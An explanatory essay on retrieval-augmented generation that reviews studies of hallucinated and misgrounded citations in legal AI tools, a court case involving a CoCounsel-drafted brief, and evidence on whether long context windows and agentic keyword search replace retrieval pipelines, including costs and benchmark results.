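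The study's main weakness is now its age. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that it predates both companies' current assistants, Westlaw's CoCounsel and LexisNexis's Protégé. The language models behind such tools have improved a great deal since early 2024, so 17% and 33% can't be taken as error rates for products on sale today. The causes of the errors are likely to outlast those rates, because any system that searches a collection of documents can retrieve the wrong one or misread what it finds.

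### What later evidence adds

The most favourable evidence comes from *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. Law firms supplied 200 legal research questions with reference answers, and Vals AI gave the questions to ChatGPT and three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Practising lawyers answered the same questions within two weeks, using any resources except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

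The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised tools, at 80%, but scored six points lower than they did on sources. When it couldn't find a judgment or law, it often disclosed this and answered from its training, which sometimes earned partial credit. The Stanford and Yale team also found answers without support from a source, but here the user could see that the support was missing.

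These scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones. The Stanford and Yale scorers labelled an answer hallucinated if it contained a single false statement, whereas Vals AI averaged graded marks, so a mostly correct answer could still score well. Vals AI also told the tools which jurisdiction to search, which removed one source of error. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and vendors could withdraw before publication, so the results may favour products that did well. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one participant. Even so, the report is good evidence that AI tools can match or beat lawyers who work without them on many research questions. It also shows how misleading an AI error rate can be without a human error rate for comparison, which the earlier study did not include.

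Scores were 14 points lower on average for the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions, though ChatGPT's did not fall. Everyone struggled with the one question that covered all 50 states. LexisNexis and Westlaw now advertise 50-state surveys. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Westlaw's advertising promises "current and thorough findings" from a single search of every state. A tool built for such surveys may well do better than a chatbot, as Vals AI expected.

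*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial of NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning a chosen set of documents. Experienced public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, put 100 queries to it. It had only a small collection of relevant briefs to search, yet 66% of its answers had problems. Some cited sources that didn't exist or referred to real ones incorrectly, and others missed legal subtleties. The 66% also includes answers that were only incomplete or too wordy, so it isn't a hallucination rate. In an interview for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), one defender said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants often cited cases that did not support the principle in question.

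The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with this kind of error in *United States v. Farris* on 3 April 2026. A court-appointed lawyer was challenging his client's sentence for drug trafficking. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file name of his brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results". Westlaw's CoCounsel has the same name as the assistant that Casetext said in 2023 did not make up facts. The lawyer admitted that a member of his staff had uploaded case documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He had then worked on the draft for six hours without properly checking its citations.

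Every authority the judges listed was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them, and the judges could not find similar wording anywhere else. The brief also said the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In another case, the court had ruled for the defendant on a point that had no bearing on this appeal. The judges removed the lawyer from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They also cited the Stanford and Yale study as a warning that tools from trusted legal companies can be inaccurate.

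One brief cannot show how often CoCounsel makes mistakes, and drafting a brief is a different task from answering a research question. The brief does show which checks would have helped. Software that only confirmed that each cited case existed would have passed it. A text search would have caught the three false quotations, but a person or program would have had to read and understand *Washington* to find out what the court had decided.

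## Whether long inputs and agentic search replace it

People who say that RAG is dead usually mean either that context windows can now hold whole documents, so nobody needs to cut documents into passages and fetch a few, or that language models have become good at agentic search. In agentic search, the model chooses its own queries, opens and reads files, and searches again.

The programmer Fabio Akita makes both arguments in AkitaOnRails' *Is RAG Dead?* (2026). In 2023, he writes, the model was expensive and could read very little, so the search had to be selective. Now the model is the best reader in the system, so a crude search can return too much and leave the model to sort the results. He also complains that cutting documents into passages for a vector database splits tables in half, and that embeddings go out of date when a file changes. When a search by embedding fails, he adds, it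 returns a plausible but wrong passage and no clue about the cause, whereas a failed keyword search at least shows that the word wasn't there. For most projects he would leave the files as they are, find the relevant ones by keyword and load them whole.

*The RAG Obituary*, an essay by a developer of financial research platforms, goes further. According to daily.dev's summary, the author argues that agents with simple search tools do better than elaborate pipelines because they can read complete documents and follow the cross-references in them.

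### What fits in the window, and what it costs

Willison had 4,000 tokens to work with in January 2023. According to LightOn's *RAG is Dead, Long Live RAG*, Anthropic's Claude offered 100,000 that May, and Google's Gemini offered a million in February 2024. By April 2026, several leading models could accept a million.

Whether a million-token window is enough depends on the size of the collection. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 120,000-word manual comes to about 160,000 tokens and fits easily. The original RAG model's Wikipedia index holds about 2.1 billion words, or 2.8 billion tokens, which is about 2,800 times the size of the window.

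The table below uses the price Akita gives for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, $3 per million input tokens. Providers charge about a tenth of the full price for text they have recently processed and cached. The table excludes the cost of writing the answer, which is about the same in every row.

| Text in the prompt | Tokens | Input cost per question | If cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages of 300 tokens | 1,500 | $0.0045 | – |
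| A 120,000-word manual | 160,000 | $0.48 | $0.05 |
| A full window | 1,000,000 | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| All of the 2018 Wikipedia index, in 2,800 separate prompts | 2.8 billion | $8,400 | $840 |

Even with caching, sending the manual costs about ten times as much per question as sending five passages. Falling prices don't change this ratio, because they make the passages cheaper too. Husain and Clavié (2025) made the same objection in *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead*, arguing that million-token windows do not change the economics of putting everything into every query.

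Akita replies that tokens are the cheapest part of the system. He estimates that building a reliable pipeline takes an engineer 40 to 80 hours, or $1,600 to $3,200 at his rates. With the manual in the cache, the pipeline would save about four cents a question and pay for itself after roughly 37,000 to 74,000 questions. Without caching, it would break even after 3,400 to 6,700. These figures leave out maintenance, which strengthens his case. A small company with one manual may never ask that many questions, but a busy customer-service site could reach those numbers quickly.

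Caching works best when many people ask about the same unchanged text. If the documents change every hour, or each employee has permission to read a different set, less of the cache can be reused. The vector-database company Pinecone lists enforcing access rights among RAG's advantages. That is a good reason not to put every company file into one prompt, though a simple permissions filter could also choose which whole documents to include. The delay from reading long inputs is harder to avoid, and Akita accepts that a system that must answer within a tenth of a second has no time to read 100,000 tokens.

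### Whether models read long inputs well

Early comparisons of retrieval and long inputs had different winners as the models changed. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) recounts three from 2024. In one, Meta's Llama 2 with a 4,000-token window and simple retrieval matched a version with a 16,000-token window that was given the full document. In another, GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window did better on several benchmarks with the whole document than with retrieved passages. The third found that retrieval could beat the full document if the passages stayed in their original order. Pipelines often sort passages by similarity to the question, which can put an exception before the rule it modifies.

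The best-known comparison of that year is Google DeepMind's *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* As AkitaOnRails summarises it, long inputs gave better answers on average when the model had enough resources, but retrieval used far fewer tokens. The researchers proposed Self-Route, in which the model decides for each question whether retrieved passages are enough or it needs the full text. This saved many tokens with little loss of accuracy. *LaRA*, a larger comparison from 2025, ran 2,326 test cases on 11 models and found that neither method was better overall. Retrieval did better on dialogue, and long inputs did better on questions about Wikipedia articles. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) still describes long inputs as more accurate but much more expensive.

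The results vary partly with the kind of question. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that long inputs are better when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and that retrieval is better when the evidence is sparse and the search finds it. One passage may be enough to tell an employee how many physiotherapy sessions the health plan covers. But if she asks which benefits exclude new staff, parts of the answer could be anywhere in the handbook, and a search that returns five passages will probably miss some of them.

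The main evidence against long inputs is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models. Chroma sells a vector database, so it benefits if long inputs work badly, but it published the code so others can repeat the tests. Its researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that the sentence answered. They then lengthened the surrounding text while keeping the question and the sentence the same. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence had less similar wording.

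They also added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that don't answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

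Other groups reported similar problems in 2025. The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* mentions a test by LMU Munich and Adobe Research in which even reasoning models did much worse on longer inputs when they could not rely on matching words. The models in all these tests are more than a year old, and current ones may cope better. The distractor result is also a problem for pipelines, because the wrong passages a retriever fetches, such as last year's health plan, are usually distractors.

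### Letting the model run the search

A RAG pipeline searches before the language model has read anything, while an agent can use what it has just read to decide what to look for next. If the handbook's page on physiotherapy refers to a list of exclusions in an appendix, the agent can open the appendix, which a pipeline might never fetch.

Claude Code, the programming agent that Anthropic launched in February 2025, is the usual example. It searches with grep, a command that lists every line containing a given word or pattern. In the talk *RAG is dead, right??* (2026), Rogut cites Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that early versions used RAG with a local vector database but that agentic search worked better. After Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code in March 2026, Akita found that Claude Code also uses grep to search the records of its own past sessions.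 This method suits programming unusually well because a function has the same name everywhere in the code. Akita accepts that embeddings are better for customer support, where people rarely use the same words as the help pages.

Unlike a standard pipeline, Claude Code searches repeatedly and uses keywords instead of embeddings. In *Keyword search is all you need*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested both changes together by comparing a keyword-searching agent with a standard pipeline that fetched up to five passages of 300 tokens. Despite the paper's title, the agent's answers were less correct on all five small document sets, averaging 91% of the pipeline's score. On company filings the agent did better, with about 30% correct compared with the pipeline's 24%. Both systems used Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so a current agent would probably do better.

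In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues compared an agent built at NVIDIA with a system that used the same embedding search. The only difference was that the agent could run any number of searches. They scored both from 0 to 100 on how close to the top of the first ten results the relevant documents appeared. The agent scored 4.9 points higher on business documents and 12.5 points higher on a benchmark where the link between question and document takes some reasoning, as when a maths problem calls for a theorem that shares none of its wording.

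The agent was also much slower than a single search, averaging 107 seconds per question on the business documents compared with 0.67 seconds. It read an average of 764,000 tokens per question, which would cost about $2.30 at the Sonnet price above, nearly five times as much as putting the whole 160,000-token manual in the prompt. Caching would lower the bill considerably, because an agent rereads its earlier steps each time it takes a new one.

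*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two search agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 830 difficult research questions. One searched about 100,000 documents by embedding and answered 69% of the questions correctly, at a total cost of $1,440. The other searched the raw files with grep and similar commands and answered 80% correctly for $1,016. The grep agent answered 176 questions that the embedding agent missed. In 142 of these, the embedding agent had found at least one of the documents it needed, and in 59 it had found all of them. The grep agent's main advantage was therefore what it could do after finding a document, such as checking an exact phrase or searching for a name it had just read.

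The keyword agent also ran inside Claude Code and the other one did not, so the software around the model may account for part of the 11 points. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that effect can be. The researchers, from the consultancy PwC, tested ten pairings of a model with the software that runs it, using 116 questions about long chat histories. Grep beat embedding search in all ten when the results went straight into the model's context. When the software saved the results to a file that the model had to open, embedding search won in five. This change alone lowered GPT-5.4's score with grep from 93.1% to 55.2%.

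Their results for grep are also less clear than they look. In half of the pairings, the software gave the model 15 embedding search results before it started, even in tests meant to use only grep. They also report two very different scores, 76.7% and 94.0%, for what appears to be the same test of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. They do not claim that grep is better in general, and their results would not support that claim.

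### Large collections still need an index

Grep reads through the files each time it runs, which becomes a problem as a collection grows. Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages to their documents and repeated the test on 100 questions. Doubling the collection to 200,000 documents lowered the keyword agent's accuracy by 13.6 points. At 400,000, it answered 37.5% correctly and reached its command limit on 20 questions.

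Several of the same researchers then also gave the agent a search index. In *DR-DCI* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues let it use the index to copy promising documents into a small folder, then search that folder with grep. On the 830 questions, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, improved from 62.9% to 71.2%. The average time per question fell from 52 minutes to under two and a half, and the total cost fell from $88 to $35. When the collection grew from 100,000 to 10 million documents, the score on 100 questions fell only from 80 to 70. But the added documents were random, and a company archive full of old versions of the same policy might be harder to search.

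When Lu and colleagues stopped the agent from searching across the documents in its folder, its score dropped from 82 to 40. When they replaced the embedding index with a traditional keyword index, the score dropped only to 80, which is too small a difference to mean much on 100 questions. In this test the agent needed an index, but a keyword index worked about as well as one built on embeddings. That supports Akita's doubts about vector databases, but not the idea that grep alone is enough. Akita also says that very large collections need some kind of index.

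Companies that sell search agents have combined the methods too. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in November 2025 that adding embedding search made its agent 12.5% more accurate on average. The comparison was with grep alone, according to Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search*. The gain is relative, so an agent that got 60% of answers right with grep would get 67.5% with both. Cursor ran the test on its own private benchmark. Rogut, who cited the figure as evidence that RAG is alive, works for turbopuffer, which supplies Cursor's vector search.

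The effect on Cursor's users was smaller. In projects of at least 1,000 files, they kept 2.6% more of the agent's code when it had embedding search. Across their requests, 2.2% more left them dissatisfied when it didn't. Many requests don't need a search by meaning, which would lower the average benefit. Cursor may also rely on embeddings less than it used to. In the forum thread *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a reply on the company's behalf says the agent now works mainly with grep and file reads, especially with newer models trained for that kind of search.

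An index also brings back the problem of keeping up with changing data. Cursor processes changed files every five minutes, while grep always searches the current version. But an index saves agents from repeating work. In Rogut's example, an agent uses 6,314 tokens to find out how one feature of a program works, and another agent has to do it again the next day. With an index, the same step takes 424 tokens.

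### Which RAG is dead

The machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain thinks much of this dispute comes from the name. In hamel.dev's *Is RAG dead?* (2025), he points out that Claude Code still retrieves text and gives it to a language model, but finds the text through agentic search instead of a vector database. Ben Clavié, who wrote a series on the subject with him, argues in hamel.dev's *I don’t use RAG, I just retrieve documents* that better retrieval has replaced the simple RAG of 2023, much as a better kind of drive, rather than more memory, replaced the hard drive. Despite his title, Akita ends up close to this view, writing that RAG did not die and that its retrieval part just became simpler and cheaper.

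Agentic search is therefore RAG in the broad sense, and the evidence against RAG is mostly evidence against the fixed pipeline, which searches once, by embedding. Even the case against the pipeline is incomplete, because it is still far faster and cheaper than an agent and may be just as accurate for a simple question about one passage. The only real alternative to RAG here is putting a whole manual into every prompt, because that involves no search. It works for collections that fit in the context window and don't get too many questions.

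Most of these studies scored only final answers or the ranking of documents, so they provide little evidence about misgrounded citations like those in the legal tools. Subramanian and colleagues did measure how well answers agreed with their source text, and their agent scored 94.5% as high as the pipeline. Unlike a single search, an agent could in principle check whether a later case had overruled the one it was about to cite, but it might not do so.
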